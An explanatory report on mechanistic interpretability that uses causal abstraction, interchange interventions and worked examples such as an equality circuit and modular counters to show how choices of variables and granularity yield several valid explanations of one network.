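# How the choice of granularity and high-level variables gives one neural network several explanations

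## Neural networks and algorithms as causal models

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by its internal workings. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside, often billions of them, and nobody writes down the method those numbers carry out. An interpretability researcher studies the numbers and the values the network produces while it runs, then proposes a simpler algorithm that does the same job in the same way. The researcher can usually propose more than one such algorithm for the same network, because they have to decide which parts of the network to treat as a single unit and which of those parts' values to treat as the same. Different decisions lead to different descriptions, several of which may be true of the network at once.

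### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps, each done by a *unit*, or neuron. The unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and usually a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function to get its *activation*. A common function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer feed the next. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations depend on the input.

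Most current language models are transformers, networks that split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. The running state of these lists is called the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and adds its output to. After any layer, the stream therefore equals the initial lists plus the outputs of all the parts up to that point. The parts are *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and *MLP blocks* (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the numbers at each position separately through a wide layer of units. A *component* is one attention head or one whole MLP block.

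Because the outputs add up, a head in an early layer can directly affect any later component, not only those in the next layer. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and edges that, on the researcher's account, produces one particular behaviour. One much-studied circuit consists of two attention heads that together let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, name the two standard checks on a proposed circuit. It should reproduce the behaviour on its own, and removing it should impair the behaviour. Some researchers instead use single units as nodes, and others use *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that they take to represent some property of the input.

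### An algorithm that tests for equality

A *causal model* is a set of variables together with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. Networks and algorithms both fit this format. In a network, each unit can be a variable, and its weights and function supply the rule; in an algorithm, the variables are the intermediate results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with seven variables, each of which is either 0 or 1:

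- A1, A2, A3 and A4 are the inputs.
- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the output, is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

This is the *equality circuit*. "Circuit" here means wires and logic gates, not a subset of a network. The circuit is based on a task from psychology in which an experimenter shows a child or a chimpanzee two pairs of objects and asks whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second.

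On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), A1 equals A2, so B1 is 1. A3 differs from A4, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 differ, so C is 0.

An *intervention* fixes a variable at a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. If we keep the same input and fix B2 at 1, B1 is still 1, so B1 and B2 are now equal and C becomes 1. While B2 is fixed, it no longer depends on A3 or A4, so changing them does not affect the output.

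Interventions matter because outputs alone are not enough to identify the algorithm a system follows. Consider a program that reads the four inputs from left to right, counts the ones, and answers 1 when the total is even. It gives the same output as the equality circuit for all sixteen input combinations. But none of its variables records whether A3 equals A4, so fixing B2 in the circuit has no counterpart in the program.

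### Swapping values between inputs

In the equality circuit it is easy to set B2 to 1. In a network it is not, because the counterpart of B2 would be some collection of activations, and nobody knows in advance which activations amount to "equal". An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, gets round the difficulty by letting the system supply the value itself. The researcher runs the system on a *source* input and records the values in the part under study. Then the researcher runs it on a *base* input, overwrites that part with the recorded values, and lets the rest recompute. On the equality circuit, with B2 as the part under study, one such swap looks like this:

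| Run | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source input | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base input with B2 from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both inputs give 0 when run normally, because only the first pair matches in the base and only the second pair matches in the source. The combination gives 1.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network follows the equality circuit. The network is the *low-level model* and the equality circuit is the *high-level model*. The researcher also needs an *alignment*, which states which part of the network corresponds to each high-level variable and which activations correspond to each of its values. If a group of units corresponds to B2, replacing its activations in the base run with those from the source run should change the network's answer from 0 to 1. *Interchange intervention accuracy*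 is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. Sixteen inputs give 256 ordered pairs of base and source for each of B1 and B2, so there are 512 possible swaps. When there are too many inputs to try every pair, researchers test a random sample. A perfect score supports the claim that the high-level model is an *abstraction* of the network, which roughly means that corresponding interventions on the two have the same effects.

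Scores below 100% on this task need care because a group of units that plays no part in it would still score 50% in a network that otherwise answers correctly. Swapping those units would leave the network's answer unchanged, and that answer would match the prediction whenever base and source agree on B2, which is true of half of all pairs.

The measure can also show that a network doesn't match an algorithm even when the network makes no mistakes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network for logical AND, with inputs p and q that are each 0 or 1. One hidden unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q, the other computes 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs "true" when their sum is more than 1. Only (1, 1) gives such a sum, 1.05, so the network is right on all four inputs. The natural hypothesis is that the first unit carries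 p and the second carries q. We can test this with (0, 1) as the base, where the second unit is 0.5, and (1, 0) as the source, where the first unit is 0.45. Putting the first unit's source value into the base run gives a sum of 0.95, so the network outputs "false". The algorithm, with p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, outputs "true".

Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%. One further training step, designed to make the swaps come out right, raised the accuracy to 100% and left the network's ordinary answers unchanged. No actual input puts the two hidden units at 0.45 and 0.5 together, so the failed swap tests the network in a state it never enters by itself. That is a fair objection to the test if only the four inputs matter. It has less force if the claim is that the network handles p and q separately, because that claim is about what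 would happen if one of them changed and the other did not.

### Why an algorithm, and why more than one

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network. The weights, activation functions and input determine every output, and anyone with a computer can check each step. But this account doesn't give any principle that a person could understand and act on. Geiger and colleagues compare this to the study of the mind, where one can describe the brain's biochemistry at one extreme and observable behaviour at the other, but much of the interest lies in the procedures in between.

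An algorithm also helps predict what a network will do on untried inputs, which is hard to infer from its weights or from its output on a single input. Suppose a child passes the pairs test with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child uses the equality circuit and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also pass when arrows replace the faces, and failure would count against the hypothesis. Similarly, a language model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers should do as well in Turkish lira as in Canadian dollars, provided that it has matched the new question to the old procedure. In 2025 experiments cited by Geiger and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that locating causally meaningful variables inside a model helped to predict its behaviour on such variants.

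Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe two ways to look for the algorithm a network implements. Bottom-up work isolates a circuit and then assigns a meaning to its parts, while top-down work starts from candidate algorithms and tries to align them with the network. Both require someone to choose variables, and the choices can vary widely. A causal model of a network can have as little as a single hidden variable that holds the final answer, or as much as a variable for every neuron, perhaps a billion of them, with rules no more complicated than a multiplication and a sum. Sun and Toneva conclude that interpretations cannot be unique, because changing the high-level variables or the alignment yields a different one.

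Even a small network can have several explanations. Suppose that a network follows the equality circuit and that two people study it. One reports that the network computes whether the first pair matches (B1), then compares the result with the two remaining inputs in a single step. The other reports that it computes whether the second pair matches (B2), then compares that result with the first two inputs in a single step. Each runs every interchange intervention that the proposed algorithm allows and scores 100%. Neither has made an error, and their algorithms differ only because they chose different variables. This leaves open whether the two explanations are rivals or partial views of one mechanism, and whether an explanation that includes both B1 and B2 would be better or only longer.

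A very large number of explanations can survive testing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one that computes exclusive or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. When they started from candidate algorithms instead of circuits, they tested just two and found 159 perfect alignments, some for each algorithm.

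The problem also seems to occur outside toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extends the finding to Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though without the exhaustive search that is possible in tiny networks.

This multiplicity has several sources. One is the network itself, which may contain several sets of parts that can each do the same job. Another is the method of testing. In the experiments of *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting a group of neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. This report is about a third source, the choice of variables and level of detail. Méloux and colleagues excluded it from their count as far as they could. They called two explanations incompatible only if both had the same goal and the same simplification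 strategy, reasoning that explanations at different levels of abstraction are often compatible.

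## The choices that turn a network into an algorithm

A network and the equality circuit have no variables in common, so a researcher who claims that the network follows the circuit has to translate one into the other. That translation involves several decisions that the network doesn't determine.

### Two routes to the same state

Suppose that someone fixes part of a network at chosen values and wants to know what this does in the algorithm's terms. They can let the network recompute and then translate its new state into the algorithm's variables. Or they can translate the intervention itself, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. If both routes end in the same state, for every intervention in the set that the researcher cares about, the algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network. Write i for the intervention on the network, τ for the translation of states and ω for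 the translation of interventions. The requirement is then:

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i)

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this notion in 2017. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate it with an election. In the detailed model, each of 99 voters is for or against a proposal, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of yes votes in each group and which side won. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but making voter 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarse model, because the total for that voter's group also depends on the other 32 members. They therefore allow interventions only on the advertisements. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that a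 version of the example also permits interventions on a whole group, since fixing all 33 votes fixes the total.

Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformation is too permissive because the researcher chooses ω separately from τ, and a convenient choice of ω can hide differences between the two models that ought to matter. They define a series of stricter notions ending in *constructive abstraction*, which they expect to be the most useful in practice. It starts from an alignment in which no two high-level variables share a unit, and a leftover group holds the units that the algorithm ignores. For each variable, a *value map* turns its group's activations into a value of that variable. These maps determine both τ and ω, because setting a group to a pattern must correspond to setting its variable to the value that the map gives for that pattern. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction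 if the two routes agree under these translations.

### States treated as the same must lead to states treated as the same

A value map usually sends many patterns of activations to one value. The two routes agree only if all of those patterns have the same high-level effects. If two patterns both count as "unequal", for example, putting either one into the network must give the same high-level values downstream, whatever the activations in the other groups. This is the consistency condition. Beckers and Halpern give a simple violation, in which three variables are replaced by their sum even though two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

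Xia and Bareinboim (2024) give an example from nutrition in *Neural Causal Abstractions*. Someone studying the effect of food on body mass index might replace grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories, using the formula 4C + 9F + 4P. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein then become the same state, 20 calories. This is acceptable only if the body responds to both in the same way, which can't be determined from the formula.

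The condition is easy to break without noticing. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues simplify a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Two of its hidden units hold x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, with negative results replaced by zero, and the output is half the sum of x1, x2 and those two units. On the input (3, 5) the units hold 0 and 2, and the output is (0 + 2 + 3 + 5)/2 = 5. The simplified algorithm replaces the two units with a single yes-or-no variable, "the first number is at least as large", and outputs x1 for yes and x2 for no. It is right on every input. But if we replace the units' values in the run on (3, 5) with those from the input (10, 1), which are 9 and 0, the network outputs (9 + 0 + 3 + 5)/2 = 8.5, while the algorithm outputs 3. With the values from (2, 1), which are 1 and 0, the network outputs 4.5. Both pairs of values correspond to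 "yes", but the network's output differs between them. Geiger and colleagues present this simplification as an abstraction, but it doesn't meet their own definition of one.

### A network for the equality task

The paper that introduced the equality circuit also contains a network that implements it. Geiger and colleagues set its weights by hand. It has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output unit. Call the first-layer units p1 to p4, the second-layer units q1 to q4 and the output y:

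- p1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and p2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- p3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and p4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- q1 = ReLU(p1 + p2 − p3 − p4) and q2 = ReLU(p3 + p4 − p1 − p2)
- q3 = ReLU(p1 + p2) and q4 = ReLU(p3 + p4)
- y = ReLU(q1 + q2 − 0.99q3 − 0.99q4)

The network's answer is C = 1 (the relations match) when y is 0, and C = 0 (they do not match) when y is above 0. When each input value is 0 or 1, p1 + p2 is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and p3 + p4 is 0 or 1 in the same way for the second pair. This gives four cases, each covering four of the sixteen input combinations.

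| First pair | Second pair | q1, q2, q3, q4 | Sum before the last ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| unequal | equal | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| equal | unequal | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| unequal | unequal | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 | yes |

We now align B1 with the group {p1, p2} and B2 with {p3, p4}. The value map for B1 is 1 if p1 = p2 and 0 otherwise, and the map for B2 does the same with p3 and p4. The second layer goes into the leftover group. We reuse the swap from the equality circuit, with base (1, 1, 0, 1) and source (0, 1, 1, 1). In the base run, the first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer is "no". In the source run, p3 and p4 are both 0. Copying them into the base run makes the whole first layer zero, so y is 0 and the answer becomes "yes", as the circuit predicts.

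All 512 single swaps succeed because everything after the first layer depends only on p1 + p2 and p3 + p4. Swapping {p1, p2} replaces the first sum with the source's and leaves the second unchanged, which matches the effect of swapping B1 in the circuit. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both count as "unequal", can be merged because they have the same sum. Swapping both groups at once, from two different sources, also works because each swap changes only its own group's sum.

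We can rule out some proposals without any swaps. Suppose a researcher thinks that {p1, p2} stores the first input. Those units hold the same pattern, (0, 0), on (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), but the first input is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. No value map can send one pattern to both 0 and 1, so the proposal fails.

### The same network with a different grouping

Someone who looks at the second layer might describe the network differently. Units q1 and q2 are both 0 when the two relations match, and one of them is 1 when they don't. This suggests an algorithm with one hidden variable, D, which is 1 if the relations match, and an output C that copies D. We align D with {q1, q2} and leave out everything else between input and output. The algorithm gives the right output on all sixteen inputs.

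The algorithm predicts the network's answers less well under interchange interventions. In one example, the base is (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs are unequal and the second layer is (0, 0, 1, 1). The source is (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the first pair is unequal and q1 and q2 are 1 and 0. Replacing the base's q1 and q2 with the source's makes the second layer (1, 0, 1, 1). The sum before the last ReLU is then 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −0.98, so the output y is 0 and the network answers "yes". The algorithm takes D = 0 from the source, so it predicts "no".

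The table gives the same sum for every kind of swap. The number of swaps in each cell is the number of base inputs times the eight sources of that kind.

| Base input | Source relations match (prediction: yes) | Source relations don't match (prediction: no) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs equal (4 inputs) | 0: yes, 32 pass | 1: no, 32 pass |
| One pair unequal (8 inputs) | −0.99: yes, 64 pass | 0.01: no, 64 pass |
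| Both pairs unequal (4 inputs) | −1.98: yes, 32 pass | −0.98: yes, 32 fail |

So 224 of the 256 swaps pass, or 87.5%. The others fail because q3 and q4 keep their base values. When both pairs are unequal, those two units together subtract 1.98, more than the 1 that a mismatch signal adds.

As with the AND network, the failing swaps create a state that no real input produces, and on real inputs q3 and q4 never change the answer. But the proposed algorithm requires C to depend only on D, and the swaps show that this does not hold for {q1, q2}. Swaps on the first layer don't have this problem because any pattern in {p1, p2} can occur alongside any pattern in {p3, p4}.

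There are two ways to repair the description. One is to align D with all four second-layer units, which raises the score to 256 out of 256 because the output then receives nothing from outside the group. This changes the grouping but not the algorithm. The other is to keep D on {q1, q2} and change the rule for C, so that the answer is "no" only if D = 0 and at least one pair in the input is equal. This also passes every swap, but the explanation is less tidy because C now depends directly on the inputs as well as on D.

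### What the definition leaves open

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any alignment: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The definition of abstraction specifies when the result is consistent, but not which variables or values to merge. A researcher can also rotate the activation space before grouping anything, which adds more candidates.

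Leaving units out amounts to a causal claim, though it looks like the most harmless of the three operations. Xia and Bareinboim describe a drug that patients take in two doses. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both, and the drug works only for wealthier patients. A simplified model drops wealth and has just two variables, full treatment and recovery. It reproduces the observed recovery rate of about 85% among people who took both doses. If doctors gave both doses to everyone, only 50% would recover, but the model would still predict 85%. Merging the doses is harmless here because every incomplete course has the same effect on recovery. The error comes from dropping wealth, which influences both remaining variables.

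The equality network shows when it is safe to leave units out. The circuit with B1 and B2 leaves out the second layer and loses nothing, because all the information in that layer comes from units that the circuit keeps. But the algorithm with D leaves out q3 and q4, which carry information that bypasses D.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, argue that researchers should test such omissions instead of assuming they are harmless. They built ten systems with known correct explanations, including a simulated gas and a simulated microprocessor, and compared more than thirty ways of scoring explanations. In six further experiments, they paired a valid explanation with a subtly broken one. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the broken explanation in two of the six. One weakness is that it compares only outputs,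 whereas the definition of abstraction requires every high-level variable to have the correct value. Causal error measures that never disturbed the omitted parts missed two of the six broken explanations, and the only measures that caught all six did disturb those parts. Even these measures test an alignment that somebody has already proposed, and Méloux and colleagues concede that a sufficiently contrived map would still pass.

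The researcher also decides which interventions count. The value map for B1 maps p1 = p2 to "equal". If we set both units to 1 and keep the second pair equal, then q1 and q3 are both 2, the final sum is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network outputs "no". The circuit, with B1 = 1 and B2 = 1, outputs "yes". No input produces this pattern, since x1 would have to be both larger and smaller than x2. Geiger and colleagues allow value maps that are undefined for such patterns, so the circuit is still a constructive abstraction under their definition. Beckers and Halpern require a value for every pattern the units could take, so the circuit with this map fails their definition if p1 and p2 may take any real value. Lorenz and Tull call the weaker standard, which covers only values that inputs can produce, *interchange abstraction*.

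The range of inputs matters just as much. The equality network works on zeros and ones, but on (1, 0, 0.001, 0), where both pairs are unequal, the final sum is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, and the network wrongly outputs "no". A narrow range of inputs can hide this kind of failure, and it can also hide a false explanation. Consider a network that copies its first input to a hidden unit and from there to the output, and does not use its second input. Suppose that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) count as inputs, and a researcher proposes that the network copies its second input instead. The proposal passes every test, because it gives the right output on both inputs and correctly predicts the effect of fixing the hidden unit at 0 or 1. But it is wrong about which input matters. On (1, 0), it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

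One response is to add a condition to the explanation, "valid when the two inputs are equal". The predictions are then right, but a reader would still believe that the second input causes the output. Requiring every explanation to hold for all conceivable inputs is too strict, because networks often learn procedures that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, and a description of the typical case is still useful. The range of inputs is therefore part of the explanation, and leaving it out makes the claim vaguer than it seems.

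### Matching each rule to a piece of the network

Constructive abstraction requires the high-level variables to have the values the algorithm predicts after every permitted intervention, but it does not require an identifiable part of the network to carry out each of the algorithm's rules. For example, a network might output b + x − x′, where x is an input, x′ is a hidden unit that copies x, and b is a hidden unit that copies a second input. In the proposed algorithm, the output copies b, x is an input with no effect, and x′ goes into the leftover group. This is a constructive abstraction because x′ equals x after every permitted intervention, so the two cancel. But no part of the network computes the output from b alone. The output unit also takes x and x′ as inputs, and changing x′ by itself would change the output.

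Lorenz and Tull rule out such cases with a stricter notion, *mechanism-level* abstraction, which was already implicit in an earlier paper by Englberger and Dhami. Each high-level rule must correspond to a piece of the network that takes in only the units aligned with the rule's inputs and produces the units aligned with the rule's output. Running the piece and translating its result must give the same value as translating the piece's inputs and applying the rule. This applies the two-route requirement to each rule separately.

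For deterministic models such as ordinary neural networks, Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction meets this standard exactly when, for every high-level variable V, units aligned with other variables influence V's units only through the units aligned with V's direct inputs. In the cancelling example, x reaches the output without passing through b, so the condition fails.

The equality circuit with B1 and B2 satisfies this condition. The rule for B1 corresponds to p1 and p2, which read only x1 and x2. The rule for C corresponds to the second layer together with y, which read only the first layer. We can therefore check the rules separately. The rules for B1 and B2 have four possible inputs each, and the rule for C has nine, because each first-layer group can hold three patterns. If these 17 checks succeed, all 512 swaps must succeed too, so we don't have to run them. For the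 algorithm with D on {q1, q2}, we can see the problem from the wiring alone, because the inputs reach y through q3 and q4 without passing through D's units.

Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all interesting constructive abstractions already satisfy this stricter standard. Transformers look like a difficult case, because the residual stream lets an early component affect a late one directly. If an algorithm's steps correspond to single attention heads in successive layers, the network will usually still have direct paths that skip intermediate steps, even if those paths carry little of importance.

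The stricter standard also does not distinguish explanations that agree on a narrow range of inputs. In the network that copies its first input, suppose we treat the two inputs as one variable that can only be (0, 0) or (1, 1). The part of the network from this variable to the hidden unit then also fits the rule "copy the second input", because the two inputs are always equal.

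## Nested and cross-cutting explanations

Researchers can often simplify one exact abstraction of a network into another. The abstractions of one network therefore form an ordered family, in which some are simplified versions of others and some pairs are related only through a more detailed description that contains both. The equality circuit is a small example.

### Dropping variables

If we leave the circuit's four inputs and its output alone, we can keep both of its hidden variables (B1 and B2), only one of them, or neither.

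| Hidden variables kept | Rule for the output C | Single swaps that test the model |
|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 1 if B1 equals B2 | 512 |
| B1 only | 1 if B1 agrees with whether A3 equals A4 | 256 |
| B2 only | 1 if B2 agrees with whether A1 equals A2 | 256 |
| Neither | 1 if an even number of inputs are 1 | none |

Dropping a variable moves its computation into another variable's rule. Once B2 is gone, the rule for C has to compare A3 with A4 itself. With no hidden variables left, the model is only a list of correct answers, and it fits the program that counts ones and the circuit equally well.

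A *coarse-graining* of a model is a simpler model made by merging variables, merging values, or leaving variables out. Two abstractions are *nested* if one is a coarse-graining of the other. The model with only B1 and the model with only B2 are each nested in the model with both variables. But these two one-variable models are *cross-cutting*, because neither is a coarse-graining of the other. For example, merging the values of B1 or leaving it out cannot produce B2. The model with both variables is their *common refinement*, the least detailed description that keeps every distinction made by either.

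The common refinement also predicts what happens when someone fixes B1 and B2 at the same time, which neither smaller model does. If both are 0, it predicts that C is 1 whatever the inputs are. The combined model can therefore fail even if each one-variable model succeeds. In the hand-built equality network, the two models can be combined because B1 and B2 correspond to groups of units that don't overlap. If the groups overlapped, setting one variable could disturb the other, and the researcher would have to test the combined model separately.

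We can also align D, the variable for whether the two relations match, with the whole second layer of the same network. We can keep or drop each of B1, B2 and D independently, which gives eight exact abstractions of this nine-unit network.

### Merging values

Merging values is more restrictive than dropping variables because of the consistency condition, which requires merged states to lead to merged states. For example, a counter that adds *modulo* 12 holds a whole number from 0 to 11. It adds each number it receives and keeps only the remainder after division by 12. A counter at 7 that receives 8 moves to 3, because 15 divided by 12 leaves 3.

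Of the 4,213,597 ways to sort twelve states into groups, only six are consistent: the groupings by remainder modulo 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. The table shows 7 + 8 under each grouping.

| Modulus | 7 becomes | 8 becomes | Sum of the two, reduced | True answer, 3, becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
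| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so adding and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then adding. Modulo 12 keeps all the values distinct, while modulo 1 merges them all and is therefore correct but uninformative.

To see why there are no others, suppose a consistent grouping puts two different states together. Adding the same number to both keeps them together, so we can shift them until one is 0. Let d be the smallest state above 0 that shares a group with 0. Adding d repeatedly shows that 0, d, 2d, 3d and so on all belong to that group. If d did not divide 12, this sequence would pass 12 and land on a state between 0 and d, which contradicts the choice of d. With d = 5, for example, it runs 0, 5, 10, 3. So d divides 12, and two states share a group exactly when they differ by a multiple of d.

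Rounding the numbers into neighbouring pairs, {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on up to {10, 11}, doesn't work, though it looks as reasonable as any of the six groupings. The pairs being added don't always determine which pair contains the answer. For example, 0 and 1 share a pair, but if the counter receives 1 they move to 1 and 2, which are in different pairs. Similarly, 7 is in {6, 7} and 8 is in {8, 9}, but adding numbers from these pairs can give answers in different pairs, since 6 + 8 gives 2 and 7 + 9 gives 4. The grouping discards whether each number is odd, and two odd numbers produce a carry.

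The failure depends on the inputs. If the counter receives only even numbers, both members of a pair always move together and the grouping is consistent.

One remainder grouping is a coarse-graining of another when its modulus divides the other's. Modulo 2 is therefore nested in modulo 4 and modulo 6, which are both nested in modulo 12. Modulo 4 and modulo 6 are cross-cutting, because 0 and 4 are the same modulo 4 but different modulo 6, while 0 and 6 are the same modulo 6 but different modulo 4. The two groupings share only whether the number is odd or even, which is modulo 2. Together they determine the state. For example, the states with remainder 3 modulo 4 are 3, 7 and 11, those with remainder 3 modulo 6 are 3 and 9, and only 3 is in both groups.

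Two researchers could thus study the same counter, with one reporting that it adds modulo 4 and the other that it adds modulo 6. Both would predict its behaviour perfectly at their own level of detail, but neither could work out the other's description from their own, except for whether the count is odd or even. Whether they disagree depends on what each takes their description to rule out.

The remainders modulo 4 and modulo 6 make 24 combinations, but only twelve occur, because the remainders must be both odd or both even. The remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 have no such constraint, so all twelve of their combinations occur, and the counter is equivalent to a modulo-3 counter and a modulo-4 counter running side by side. Yoeli (1963), in *Decompositions of Finite Automata*, proves that any machine splits in this way when it has consistent groupings of its states that together determine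 the state and whose combinations all occur. Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024), in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, define a similar product for probabilistic causal models and show that neither part of such a product has a causal effect on the other.

Yoeli also proves that a single consistent grouping is enough to split a machine into two stages. For the counter, the first stage can hold the remainder modulo 4 and the second can hold the number of fours, which is 0, 1 or 2. The state 7 is one four and a remainder of 3. If the counter receives 6, which is one four and a remainder of 2, the remainders add up to 5, so the first stage moves to 1 and carries one four. The second stage adds 1, 1 and the carry, reaches 3 and returns to 0. The result is 1, which equals 7 + 6 modulo 12. The remainder is a valid description by itself because the first stage runs without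 information from the second. The number of fours is not, because the second stage needs the carry from the first.

Coarse-graining the counter's state limits what a description can predict about its output. Someone who knows only the remainder modulo 4 can predict the displayed number only modulo 4. Suppose the counter shows no number and lights a lamp whenever its total is a multiple of 4. The remainder modulo 4 then predicts everything the lamp does, and so does the remainder modulo 12. The remainder modulo 6 does not, because it merges 0, where the lamp is on, with 6, where it is off. The choice of which behaviour to explain therefore rules out some descriptions in the family.

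A counter with a prime modulus has only two consistent groupings of its states, one that merges nothing and one that merges everything, because a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. In a counter modulo 7, for example, merging 0 with 2 forces us to merge 2 with 4, 4 with 6, 6 with 1, 1 with 3 and 3 with 5, which puts every state in one group. Researchers often train small networks on addition modulo a prime such as 113. If those networks have several explanations, the differences between them must come from something other than merging the values of the sum.

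### Why the family has an order

The counter's groupings fit together because of a general fact about deterministic systems, in which the current state and the input determine the next state. If two groupings are consistent, so is their common refinement, which puts two states together exactly when both groupings do. Suppose the system receives the same input in two states that the refinement puts together. Each grouping is consistent, so it also puts the resulting states together, and therefore the refinement does too.

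A similar argument applies to the finest common coarsening of two groupings, which puts two states together when a chain of states connects them and each neighbouring pair in the chain is merged by at least one of the groupings. An input moves each of these pairs to another merged pair, so the two states stay in the same group. An ordered family in which any two members have both a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening is a *lattice*. For the counter, the common refinement corresponds to the least common multiple of the two moduli and the common coarsening to their greatest common divisor.

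This theory is much older than the study of trained networks. Yoeli attributes the result for finite machines to Hartmanis, who took it from abstract algebra. Engineers wanted to build large machines from smaller ones, and each consistent grouping, or *closed partition*, corresponded to a possible component. Hartmanis and Stearns (1966) give the classic treatment in *Algebraic Structure Theory of Sequential Machines*, and *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) presents efficient algorithms for finding all of a machine's closed partitions.

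Yoeli repeats a warning from Hartmanis and Stearns that also applies to simplifying a network in stages. The consistent groupings of a simplified machine correspond exactly to the groupings of the original that are at least as coarse as the simplification. Once we have reduced the counter to modulo 6, we can reduce it further to modulo 3, 2 or 1, but not to modulo 4. *Algebraic Coarse-Graining of Biochemical Reaction Networks* (2019) uses the same correspondence to show that simplifying in steps gives the same results as simplifying all at once. This holds only when each step is coarser than the one before, so choosing either modulo 4 or modulo 6 early on still rules out the other.

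The loop-free ways of grouping a causal model's variables form a lattice, but combining the merges from two of them can create a loop. Suppose that unit a feeds unit b, and unit c feeds unit d, with no other connections. Grouping a with d creates no loop on its own, and neither does grouping b with c. If we make both merges, {a, d} feeds {b, c} because a feeds b, and {b, c} feeds {a, d} because c feeds d. The finest common coarsening without a loop therefore merges all four units. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026) gives the general rule that the ordinary common refinement of two loop-free groupings is always loop-free, but their finest loop-free common coarsening may be coarser than the ordinary one.

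### Systems that involve chance

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Grouping its states usually destroys this property, because the probabilities of moving between groups then depend on which state within a group the system is in. The grouping is *strongly lumpable* if any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Kemeny and Snell introduced this idea, and *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states their theorem that the grouped process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if the grouping is strongly lumpable. Strong lumpability is the consistency condition applied to the probabilities of next states instead of to the next states themselves.

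*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gas of ten molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and changes chambers with probability one half. If six molecules are in the left chamber, the number there falls by one with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, whichever six they are. The count is therefore an exact description of the gas, and knowing the positions of individual molecules doesn't help to control the future count. If one molecule moved less readily than the rest, the count would no longer be enough.

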